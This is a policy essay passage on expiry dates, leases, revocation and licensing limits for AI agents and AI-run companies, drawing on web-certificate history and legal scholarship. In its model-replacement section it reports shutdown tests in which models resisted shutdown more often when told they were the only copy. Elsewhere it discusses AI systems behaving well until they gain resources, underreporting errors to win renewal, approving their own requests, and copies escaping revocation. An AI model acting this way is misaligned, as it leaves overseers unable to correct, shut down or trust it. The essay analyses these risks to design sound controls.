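The agent register that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose covers the first five steps and leaves the length of the term open. An Australian op-ed, Cyber Daily's *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions*, adds the evidence and a way to start. A firm picks three agents and gives each a 30-day lease. Five days before the end, the owner has to report:

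- whether the job the agent was set up for still needs doing
- which of its permissions it could do without
- what went wrong during the lease and when people had to step in
- how badly a mistake by the agent could hurt the business the next day.

The firm then counts what changed at renewal, such as permissions removed and agents that lost their lease. These counts help show whether renewal has become routine. If 200 renewals in a row remove nothing, either the first grants were unusually good or nobody is reviewing them. The op-ed reports no results from such a trial.

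A fixed expiry date can come too late. An agent may finish its task on day three but keep its access until day thirty. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was right when granted but becomes excessive as the work goes on.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes making an agent's authority depend on continuing evidence of safety. A human sets the maximum authority, and software works out how much of it the current evidence justifies. Suppose a firm tested a trading agent in calm markets. In a crash, the test results would still be genuine but would no longer apply, even though the agent had not changed. The system would then cut the agent's trading limits, require human approval for each trade, or let it only make recommendations. It could restore the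 agent's authority once the evidence applied again.

Evidence-based limits would react to a crash far sooner than a monthly review would. But they depend on whether the agent is safe, and a safe agent can still be useless. An agent that reliably produces a report nobody reads would keep its full authority for years. These limits therefore work best as an addition to a lease's end date. Shajari has tested the idea only in simulated trading and makes no claim about other fields.

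Bradley (2026), in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*, describes a cheaper check, a Microsoft policy that notifies the owners of inactive agents and disables the agents' identities, with exceptions for seasonal agents. The policy should clear out many abandoned agents, but it wouldn't apply to a forgotten agent that still runs every night, because that agent counts as active.

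*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the most elaborate proposal, a legal scheme that would register every agent to an identified legal person and write the limits on its authority into contracts that software can check before each act. Expiry, a breach of the terms or unregistered copying could each end the authority of the agent and its sub-agents. A contract can also include a "call-home" clause, which requires the agent to contact its controller at set intervals. Saurabh Deochake's "heartbeat-bound" credentials, cited in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), apply a similar idea to swarms of agents. Both resemble the dead man's handle on a train, which stops the train when the driver lets go.

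A hospital could start a register next week with a spreadsheet and its existing access controls. The legal design needs registries, new protocols and other organisations willing to use them, and Blycha and colleagues have not yet written the detailed specification of the protocol that would prove an agent's authority to outsiders. Unlike a spreadsheet, though, the legal design addresses how an outsider finds out that an agent's authority has ended.

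### What happened to web certificates

Web security certificates are the closest working precedent. When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a file signed by an issuer to confirm that a cryptographic key belongs to the site's domain name. Anyone who holds the matching secret key can pose as the site until the certificate expires.

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 issuers voted in favour and five abstained, and that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to the University of Texas' *(DC) Certificate Lifespans Shrinking*. The Forum staged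 the cuts so that it could change course if problems appeared.

One main reason it gave was that the facts in a certificate go out of date, for example when a domain changes hands. The other was that revocation, which means cancelling a certificate early, does not work well, because the issuer has to find out about the problem and publish the cancellation, and then the browser has to look it up. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, noted that Chrome and Edge did not check ordinary site certificates for revocation, and that browsers which did check often carried on if the lookup failed. A browser can enforce an expiry date just by reading the certificate and its own clock. Certificates that last up to seven days carry no revocation information, as Ristić explains in *Bulletproof TLS Guide*.

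Ma and colleagues found more than 9 million cases between 2016 and 2023 in which an outsider, such as a domain's previous owner or a former hosting company, could have used a valid certificate to impersonate a site. They estimated that limiting certificates to 90 days would have prevented 42% to 70% of these cases. They had no data on how often anyone actually impersonated a site.

Short certificate lifetimes were practical only because renewal became automatic. Let's Encrypt, a free issuer, launched in 2015 with 90-day certificates. It chose 90 days to push people towards automation while leaving enough time for those who still renewed by hand, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Certbot, a common renewal program, replaces a certificate when a third of its life remains, according to the digital rights group EFF. Let's Encrypt will cut its standard lifetime to 64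 days in February 2027 and 45 days a year later. Its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* advises against renewing by hand, and heise's *Web PKI* expects most administrators to notice little difference.

This improves security, because a thief can use a stolen key for only weeks instead of a year. But an administrator who renewed by hand had a yearly occasion to consider whether the site was still worth keeping, whereas a forgotten site now renews its certificate automatically for as long as the server runs. That is not a failure of certificates, since issuers never set out to judge websites. Aas (2015), then director of Let's Encrypt, wrote that they "make poor content watchdogs". But if a firm copied this system for its AI agents, it would limit the use of stolen keys without prompting anyone to review whether the agents were still needed.

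A newer method, described in *DNS-PERSIST-01* (Frank, 2026), goes further by letting a site owner publish one standing authorisation that covers every later renewal. The authorisation lasts indefinitely unless the owner sets an end date. The issuer still checks that the record is there, so the authorisation should stop working for a domain's previous owner once the new owner removes the record. Even so, certificates that last a few weeks can now depend on a permission with no end date. A firm could easily do the same with agents by giving them access tokens that expire every hour and renewing the tokens under an approval that nobody has reviewed for three years.

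The solution is to give an agent's authority two end dates. The agent's credentials can last an hour and renew automatically, so a stolen credential soon stops working. The lease that allows those renewals can last months, and only a human can extend it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the automatic part, in which a controller grants long-lived authority as a series of short permissions and logs each renewal. If the controller cannot grant permissions that outlast the lease, automation alone cannot extend the agent's authority past that date.

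### What renewal costs

The number of renewals a year is the number of agents times 365, divided by the lease length in days. Suppose a full-time post is 1,800 hours a year and each renewal takes half an hour, though a careful review could easily take longer.

A firm with 200 agents on 30-day leases has about 2,430 renewals a year. They take about 1,220 hours, or 0.7 of a full-time post, which is manageable. A firm with 10,000 agents on 7-day leases has about 521,000 renewals a year, which would take about 145 full-time posts.

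That is 26 hours of human attention a year for each agent. For an agent that does a full-time employee's work, this is about 1.4% of a working year, probably less than a manager spends on a person. But it is far too much for an agent that files expense receipts. Reviewers would also rarely find a lease that should end. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 agents ought to lose their lease in a given year. Only about one review in 520 would identify such an agent, so a full-time reviewer would do 3,600 reviews a year and find about seven. Most people in that job would soon approve everything, and the firm would realize that a script could do the same for almost no money.

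The second firm has better options than weekly reviews:

| Design for 10,000 agents | Human reviews a year | Posts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7-day leases, all reviewed | 521,000 | 145 | Reviewers stop looking |
| 90-day leases, all reviewed | 40,600 | 11 | An agent that loses its purpose runs on for 45 days on average |
| One-year leases, all reviewed | 10,000 | 2.8 | The same agent runs on for six months on average |
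| 7-day leases, automatic renewal, random 2% reviewed | 10,400 | 2.9 | About a third of agents go a whole year without review |
| 500 powerful agents on 30-day leases with two-hour reviews, the rest on one-year leases | 15,600 | 9.4 | Somebody has to decide which agents are powerful |

Random sampling takes about as much work as annual review, and owners cannot predict when their turn will come, but chance can leave an agent unreviewed for a long time. Each agent has a 98% chance of not being reviewed in any given week, so about 35% go a year without review (0.98^52).

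The last design seems best, because reviewers spend most of their time on the agents that could do the most harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends even tighter limits in areas such as healthcare, where an agent would get access only for the length of the immediate task and, where appropriate, only after a human approves. The firm should classify agents by what their permissions allow, such as moving money or creating other agents, even if their usual work is modest. Agents' owners will want to avoid the stricter reviews, so someone else should classify the agents.

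Leases that are too short can also drive people out of the system. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained in the certificate vote, argued in a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* that the step from 100 days to 47 was too drastic and that some sites might give up encryption instead of automating. Similarly, an employee who gets tired of renewing an agent might run it under her own login. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also warns that constant requests for approval wear people out until they tick "remember my approval".

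### Renewal by another AI

A firm that cannot afford human reviewers may use a second AI system instead. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the old legal rule that one witness is no witness, and they count "one model checking one model" as a single witness. If both systems run on the same model, they may share blind spots, and a misleading record could fool both.

An AI reviewer can still do much of the review, such as listing permissions that an agent never used or flagging an owner who has left. A sensible rule would let the reviewer shorten a lease or refer it to a person, but never extend one, so that the reviewer's mistakes interrupt the agent's work rather than prolong its authority.

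A human reviewer can be just as careless, especially one who owns hundreds of agents. An owner who can spend 5% of her time on renewals has 90 hours a year, enough to review about 15 agents monthly at half an hour each. A firm could also test its reviewers by slipping in a few agents that should clearly fail, such as one whose project has closed, and counting how many they renew.

### When a lease ends in the middle of the work

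Expired certificates have caused serious failures. Sectigo (2026), which sells certificates and so has a reason to publicise these cases, lists a 90-minute outage at the Bank of England that stopped high-value and retail settlement. It also lists Google's Chromecast devices, which stopped working when a ten-year certificate from 2015 expired. The Chromecast case shows that a long term does not prevent accidents. It may make them more likely, because few people remember the expiry date after ten years.

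Very short terms have the opposite problem, because a brief failure of the renewal service can end authority that should have continued. When Let's Encrypt temporarily stopped issuing certificates in May 2026, its six-day certificates were the most exposed, according to mysites.guru (2026). If a firm has 10,000 agents on 7-day leases and renews each lease on its last day, a two-day failure of the renewal service would stop about 2,900 of them. If the firm renewed every lease at least three days early, the same failure would stop none.

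Some leases should end, and the agent then needs an orderly way to stop. If an agent loses access halfway through paying 400 suppliers, staff have to work out who got paid. The lease could allow it 24 hours to finish payments it has started, but not to begin new ones. This is a savings clause, and its time limit matters as much as it did for Section 702. Blycha and colleagues suggest narrowing an agent's powers where a complete stop would cause large losses. That is reasonable for a while, but the firm should use the time to build a substitute so that it can eventually stop the agent completely.

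### Permissions already passed on

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. If those sub-agents keep their access after the first agent's lease ends, the work can continue without anyone having renewed it. To prevent this, the *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* requires that a permission passed from one agent to another expire no later than the original. If the hospital's payment agent has ten days left on its lease and asks another agent to check bank details, the second agent gets ten days at most.

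Ending a lease early is harder, because the firm has to find every permission that came from it. Under Blycha and colleagues' design, revoking an agent's authority invalidates all the credentials derived from it. *VERA* (2026) explains that this can revoke too much or too little. Suppose the purchasing and legal departments use the same translation agent. If purchasing ends its lease and the system cuts off every agent below it, the legal department loses its translator. But a system that searches only within the firm will miss sub-agents at other companies.

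*VERA* proposes removing one link and then stopping only the agents that have no other chain of authority leading to them. This protects the legal department's translator, but an agent can also keep running after its owner decides to end it if another department has authorised it too. The register should therefore show every grant that an agent holds, so that an owner knows whether ending hers will stop the agent.

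Instructions can also outlast the authority behind them. In Shajari's example, a trading agent queues an order with valid approval, but new evidence reduces the agent's limit before the order goes out. A system that treats the queued order as already approved will send it anyway. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority. If the order carries number 41 and the current version is 42, the final gateway rejects it. The check has to happen at the moment of action because a lease can't reverse a payment that has already been sent.

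### Systems outside the issuer's reach

The issuer of a lease can withdraw only what it granted, so a lease does little to constrain an agent with its own money and computing power, or a copy made outside the rules. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that revocation does not affect an unregistered copy with no derived credential. They rely on other organisations to refuse to deal with such a copy, which works only if those organisations check.

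Outsiders may also keep trusting an agent after its authority has ended. In an 1879 English case cited by Blycha and colleagues, a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority, but he was still liable to a trader who had not been told. A firm could similarly have to honour an order from an AI agent whose authority it had already cancelled. Short-lived credentials limit this risk. If a credential lasts an hour, a supplier who checks it will rely on a cancelled agent for at most an hour.

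Other agents will carry no credential. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, warns that some act through a customer's ordinary browser session, where a bank or public service may not be able to tell them apart from the customer. Loosemore recommends limiting the action itself, through measures such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These measures apply whether or not anyone gave the agent a lease. But the confirmation has to reach the person through a channel the agent cannot use, or the agent could approve its own request.

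## Judging which other checks would hold an AI-run organisation

A lease does little to restrain an AI-run organisation that has its own money, contracts and suppliers. Charters, property limits, term limits and antitrust act on whole organisations. Five questions help in judging whether each would work on this kind:

1. Does the limit take effect if nobody acts? A charter can expire unattended, but a monopolist keeps its market until somebody sues.
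2. Is the renewer independent of the thing renewed? The second Bank of the United States lent money to members of Congress, who would vote on its charter.
3. Can society bear the lapse? Congress let the first bank's charter run out, then had to fight a war without a national bank.
4. Can officials identify the thing, so that it cannot return under another name? Medieval monasteries evaded limits on land by having friends hold it for them.
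5. Can the enforcer prevail against it? When a court in Niger ruled against the president's plan to stay in office, he replaced the judges.

A check can fail because of a bad answer to one question, even if the answers to the rest are good. For example, an independent board's decision to close a company has no lasting effect if the company can reopen the next day under a new name.

The table applies the test to a version of each check adapted to AI-run organisations. These checks have almost no track record with such organisations, so many of the answers rely on analogy.

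| | Licence with a fixed life | Limits on property | Scheduled replacement of the model | Antitrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect if nobody acts? | Yes | Partly: somebody has to value the property | Yes, if the developer hosts the model and has set a date | No |
| Independent renewer? | Yes, if an outside human body decides | Yes, if a regulator sets the cap | Rarely: the developer or the organisation picks the successor | Yes, a court |
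| Bearable lapse? | Only if someone else can take over the work | Usually | Usually, after testing | Difficult if many firms depend on one supplier |
| Identifiable? | Only with a good register | Weak: property is easy to split | Weak: successors can inherit traits and memory | Weak: separate firms may share a model |
| Enforceable? | Yes, if the company needs local banks and computing | Yes for bank accounts, poorly for cryptocurrency | Yes for hosted models, poorly for downloaded ones | Yes, but slowly |
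| Basis | Analogy with older charters | Analogy with mortmain and trusts | Evidence on retirement and inherited traits, otherwise analogy | Evidence on older monopolies and pricing software, otherwise analogy |

### A company licence that runs out

Suppose a country lets AI run a company only under a five-year licence. A board of named humans can renew the licence or end it early. Once the licence ends, the company may only settle claims, pay its debts and hand over what remains.

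Argentina is already considering companies of this kind, though with different safeguards. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI agents. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), such a company would have to declare its automation in its charter, put "Automatizada" in its name and be liable with its assets for harm its agents cause. The post, by three scholars who favour a different design, objects that a victim could not tell which company's agents were responsible, because the bill has no register for tracing them.

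Senators resumed committee debate on the bill in August, Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado*. The bill was still a proposal in late September, when iProfesional's *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados* (2026) reported that AI experts were alarmed. A rival bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies but adds rules on human responsibility and identifying real owners.

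The licence should specify who can end the company, a detail drafters can easily leave out. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had language models write constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played six or seven characters who made proposals, debated them and voted. The sessions used six families of models and produced 627 clauses. Of these, 86 dealt with ending an agent, but only 18 specified who may do it. Some 27 required due process or adjudication without naming an adjudicator, and about two-fifths set no test beyond the word "arbitrary".

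This is weak evidence about whether AI systems want to survive. The task asked for agents' rights and obligations, and protection against arbitrary termination follows fairly directly from that. The debate format may also have left little room for procedural detail, as Ricaud and Galushko acknowledge. But the gap is a useful warning to anyone who asks AI to draft the rules of an AI-run company. Only 33 of the 627 clauses mentioned humans, partly because the task cast them as visitors. One clause fell well short of independent renewal, because it would have let an agent exceed its normal limit on copying itself if 70% of a group of other agents approved.

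As with agents' leases, reviewers would need to concentrate on the most important cases. If a country had 50,000 AI-run companies and each review took 40 hours, five-year licences would mean 10,000 reviews a year and about 220 full-time posts. If only the 1,000 largest companies could apply for renewal and the rest closed when their licences expired, four or five posts would be enough. The owners of a small company could start a new one if they wanted it enough to do so.

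The board also has to be able to refuse to renew a licence. If only one company can run a city's payments, its licence will be renewed whatever the review finds, so the board should require a standby operator from the start. Large American banks already file plans for their own orderly failure, and an AI-run company could do the same. The plan should include a day's rehearsal by the standby operator.

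Benedict proposes a kill switch that regulators could use when an AI-run organisation's transactions threaten to destabilise a market. This would help in an emergency, but only if a regulator notices the danger and is willing to act. An expiry date is better suited to a company that does no dramatic harm and that nobody needs any more.

### Working out which company it is

Officials cannot shut down an organisation if they cannot tell what belongs to it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

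Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into thin and thick identity. Thin identity connects an AI agent's actions to a human who can answer for them. Thick identity, which is harder to establish, picks out a stable group of AI systems that pursue the same goals, so that a penalty falls on the group that caused the harm.

An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a proposed kind of company that humans own and AI systems run. A public register records the owners and the company's digital keys. The AI manager that holds the main key can spend the company's money and sign its contracts. It can also issue narrower permissions to other agents, for example to spend up to $100 or to act until a set date. A bank can check these permissions against the register in milliseconds. Anything an agent does with a valid permission counts as the company's act.

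An A-corp owns the money and computing power its agents need to pursue their goals. Because a court can take these away, capable agents have a reason, whether or not they feel anything, to obey the law and keep unreliable agents away from the keys. A-corps that give control to the wrong agents should run out of money and disappear.

Parts of this scheme have legal precedents. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software, though Delaware still requires a corporation's directors to be human. The argument about incentives is untested, because nobody has observed how a population of A-corps responds to lawsuits.

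An A-corp register would make it harder for a company to return under another name. It would show that the owner of a closed company had applied for a new licence, but not that a different owner had copied the old company's instructions, memory and customer records. A licensing board could treat any company that takes over most of these as a continuation of the old one. American courts sometimes apply a similar rule when a business that owes money sells its assets to a company that is a "mere continuation" of it.

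### Lasting long enough to pay for harm

Arbel and colleagues want A-corps to persist so that victims have somebody to sue and the company has something to lose. A fixed-life licence works against this. Suppose an AI-run company can gain $1 million by cheating, with a 50% chance that the harm comes to light three years later and brings a $3 million penalty. With ten years left on its licence, the company expects to pay $1.5 million, which is more than it would gain. With two years left, it expects to pay nothing, because all its money will have gone to the owners before the harm can come to light. Brazilian mayors who could not seek re-election had a similar incentive problem.

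A regulator can mostly meet both aims by ending the company's business before its liability. After the licence expires, the company could remain on the register for, say, four years, able only to answer claims. It could also deposit $3 million with a court for that period. This would restore the expected penalty in the example. This arrangement works less well for harm that takes decades to appear or costs more than the deposit, so companies that could cause such harm should also have to buy insurance that continues after they close.

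Identification also helps a regulator who wants to limit how long an AI-run organisation lasts. If an AI model stops running in one place, copies may continue elsewhere, so people can dispute whether the agent has ended. Arbel and colleagues point out that dissolving an A-corp is a definite legal event, which ends its contracts and its hold on property even if the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, survive somewhere. Their register could therefore support a fixed life for an A-corp as easily as an indefinite one.

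Arbel and colleagues expect selection to favour A-corps whose agents share coherent goals. But agents can agree on a goal that nobody else wants, and the better they co-operate, the harder the company may be to remove. Arbel and colleagues reply that a court can still confiscate the company's assets or end it. That is true unless the company has already used its wealth to buy political protection, which is one reason to set its end date before it grows rich.

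LoPucki, by contrast, warned about companies controlled by software in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). The historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly warned in 2026 that corporate personhood would hand AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The three scholars behind the A-corp answer that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registered companies are easier to control than anonymous agents. They are probably right about agents that need banks and customers, but this is a stronger argument for registration than for letting companies exist indefinitely or giving AI full control of them. A country could require both registration and a human board that can close the company.

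### Limiting what it can own

Savings matter more to an AI-run organisation than to most companies, because it may have no staff who would leave when the income stops. An organisation can live on its investments indefinitely if their real return covers its costs. At a 5% real return, that takes investments worth 20 times its annual costs. Investments worth ten times its annual costs would last about 14 years.

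Those figures assume that the organisation's costs stay the same, but computing tends to get cheaper. If the price of the computing it uses fell by 20% a year, its future computing costs would total only five times the first year's (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5). Savings of that size would cover them for ever, even with no return. A fixed dollar cap on reserves would therefore loosen every year. A better limit would be, say, 12 months of current costs, recalculated annually. Buildings and equipment would need separate treatment, because otherwise the organisation could avoid the limit by putting its savings into them.

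An AI-run organisation could get round a cap by splitting its money among several companies. Ten companies, each holding enough to cover a year's costs, could lend to one another and keep the same agents running for a decade. To prevent this, the regulator would have to add up the money held by all companies under common ownership or control, which again depends on the register. States could also compete for AI-run companies by dropping the cap, as they did with time limits on trusts.

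Arbel and colleagues also mention a licence that ties an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness. This would let useful companies grow and keep new ones small while their behaviour is unknown. But an AI system might behave well only until it had enough resources to stop. They recognise this risk but argue that a legal route to wealth at least keeps the wealth where courts can see and seize it. A sensible rule would still cap a company's size, however good its record.

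When the company dissolves, victims and creditors should be paid first. If the rest goes to the human owners, they have a motive to enforce the end date, just as feudal lords had a motive to enforce the medieval ban on gifts of land to the Church. Arbel and colleagues note that owners may also take the money and close a company whose AI managers pursue goals of their own. But the owners of a profitable company will usually want it to continue. If the money goes to the government instead, officials gain a reason to close rich companies rather than harmful ones.

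When an AI-run charity closes, it has no owners to receive its remaining assets. Existing law would usually pass them to a charity with a similar purpose, which could be another run by the same AI agents. The rules should require the assets to go to a charity that humans control.

### Replacing the model on a schedule

A term limit would require an AI-run organisation to replace its decision-making model at a set interval, such as every two years. This is practical for models that run on a developer's own computers, because developers regularly retire them for commercial reasons. Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. But popular models can be hard to retire. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained, and within days the company restored it for paying users. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February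 2026.

A model can be retired without being deleted. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

Preserving a model may make it less likely to resist retirement. In Palisade's shutdown tests, which Arbel and colleagues cite, models that already resisted did so more often when told they were the only copy and would never run again. Similar reasoning supports letting presidents return after a break. But a preserved model can come back, so the term limit should specify who may restore it and for what purpose.

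A model whose weights anyone can download is harder to retire. The developer can stop supporting it, but an organisation with its own copy can keep using it. The limit would then have to apply to the organisation, through inspections or a condition in its licence.

Training creates another problem, because developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it generate strings of numbers. A second model trained on those strings came to favour owls too, although they contained no reference to owls. The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same base model. A successor can therefore inherit a trait that nobody would notice by reading its training data, but the owl experiment doesn't show that a model would pass on a strategy for running a company in the same way.

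The effect of replacement depends on how much each successor inherits. If each one keeps 90% of an unwanted tendency, 59% remains after five replacements (0.9^5), compared with 3% if each keeps half. Nobody has measured this fraction for the behaviour of a whole organisation, which also passes on written instructions, records and tools.

Under the strictest rule, the replacement model would come from another developer, be trained without the old model's output, and receive only records that a human had checked. The old model would have no part in choosing or testing its successor. This would be expensive and could lose useful knowledge, so it makes sense mainly for organisations with a lot of power. For other organisations, routine replacement is better understood as maintenance than as a check.

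### Many companies, one model

Antitrust usually counts companies, but companies that nominally compete may depend on the same AI model. A fault or price rise at the model's developer would then affect all of them. They might also make similar decisions without communicating.

Ricaud and Galushko's experiment offers some evidence on the second danger, because one model played every character in a session. In half the sessions, one character was told to oppose the others. In two of the six model families, this opponent still voted for every provision, while in another it voted against 94% of them. Different instructions can therefore make copies of a model disagree, but a firm cannot assume that they will. The families also focused on different subjects. One devoted half its clauses to cognitive autonomy and expression, while another devoted 12%.

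The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Ten firms with 10% each score 1,000, well below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in American merger guidelines. If six of the firms use one model and four use another, counting each group as a single firm gives a score of 60² + 40² = 5,200. The true figure lies between 1,000 and 5,200, because the firms share models but still have different owners, data and instructions.

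Regulators could give each firm's system the same market conditions, with no contact between firms, and see whether systems that share a model move prices together more than systems that use different ones. They could also ask whether each firm could switch to another model within a month, and who controls the updates.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues found evidence that pricing software can weaken competition between separate firms. Where two German petrol stations competed locally, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted the software, but not if only one had. But under American law, competitors who set similar prices are not usually acting illegally unless they agreed to do so, and independent companies that buy the same model may have made no agreement.

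The usual remedies also need rethinking. A court could divide a model's developer into two companies, but if both kept copies of the model, their customers' decisions might stay just as similar. Compulsory licensing, which helped inventors build on AT&T's patents, could reduce the developer's power over price but spread the model and its faults even further. Arbel and colleagues suggest requiring developers to vary how they train models, to prevent a "monoculture of AI goals". For essential services, a simpler first step is to cap the share of the market that any one model supports.

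In their A-corp proposal, Arbel and colleagues hope that many A-corps with a stake in legal order would help restrain one that turned against it. But if most of them ran on the same model, the A-corp that misbehaved and those meant to stop it could share the same flaw.

### Competition from organisations without limits

Limits cost money, so organisations without them may outgrow those with them. Suppose two groups of companies start with equal sales. If the unrestricted group grows by 10% a year and the restricted group by 8%, the restricted group still has 41% of sales after 20 years. If the restricted group grows by only 2% a year, its share falls to 18%. Because the cost of compliance matters so much, a country should reserve expensive checks, such as bringing in an entirely different model, for the most powerful organisations.

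Registration can also bring advantages that offset some of the burden. Under the A-corp proposal, registered companies could own property, enforce contracts and offer their owners limited liability, while unregistered agents could legally do none of this. Computing suppliers would have good reason to prefer registered customers because they could sue them.

Arbel and colleagues accept that those advantages will not persuade everyone. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, agents can lie about their credentials, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are paying. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require AI agents to register and businesses to check them. Blycha and colleagues warn that unregistered agents that can copy themselves could help destabilise economies.

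A company could still move to a country with looser rules. Arbel and colleagues answer that a large country can impose conditions on access to its markets and computing, wherever a company is registered. This is a good answer for companies that sell to American customers, though it is much less convincing for those that steal from them. The history of trusts suggests that relocation is a serious risk. Rules should therefore apply wherever an organisation operates. If they applied only where it is registered, it could avoid them by registering elsewhere.

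### Renewal favours whatever wins renewals

Repeated renewal decisions can gradually fill a market with organisations that are good at winning renewal, even if none of them intends this. Suppose there are 1,000 AI-run companies, all equally useful. A tenth of them are skilled at satisfying reviewers and have a 95% chance of renewal each time, while the others have a 75% chance. After five rounds the skilled companies make up 27% of the survivors, and after ten they make up 54%.

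The numbers are invented, but human institutions do face pressure to present themselves well at review, and lobbyists already dominate many sunset hearings. AI could strengthen this pressure, because a company that presents itself successfully can be copied immediately, and a developer may train later models on the winning applications. If reviewers reward reports of low error rates, systems that underreport their errors may survive alongside systems that make few.

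One reply is that organisations face selection whether or not they have to be renewed. If nobody reviews them, those that earn or keep the most money survive, which can be a worse test of their value to the public. A review at least lets somebody choose the test, but this reply is persuasive only if the chosen test is hard to fake.

Reviewers should rely on evidence that the company does not produce, such as complaints, court records and unannounced tests. They could also question a random sample of customers and compare their answers with the company's application. Keeping renewal decisions out of the data used to train the company's models would make the models slower to learn what pleases the board, though it would be hard to enforce.

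For the most powerful organisations, a regulator could also cap the number of renewals. In the example above, the skilled companies would make up only 15% of the survivors after two rounds, and closing every company at that point would stop that share from growing. Other organisations could compete for the work, but a closed company's agents and their copies would have to sit out the next term. The public would lose some good companies, and the bar on copies would work only if officials could recognise them.
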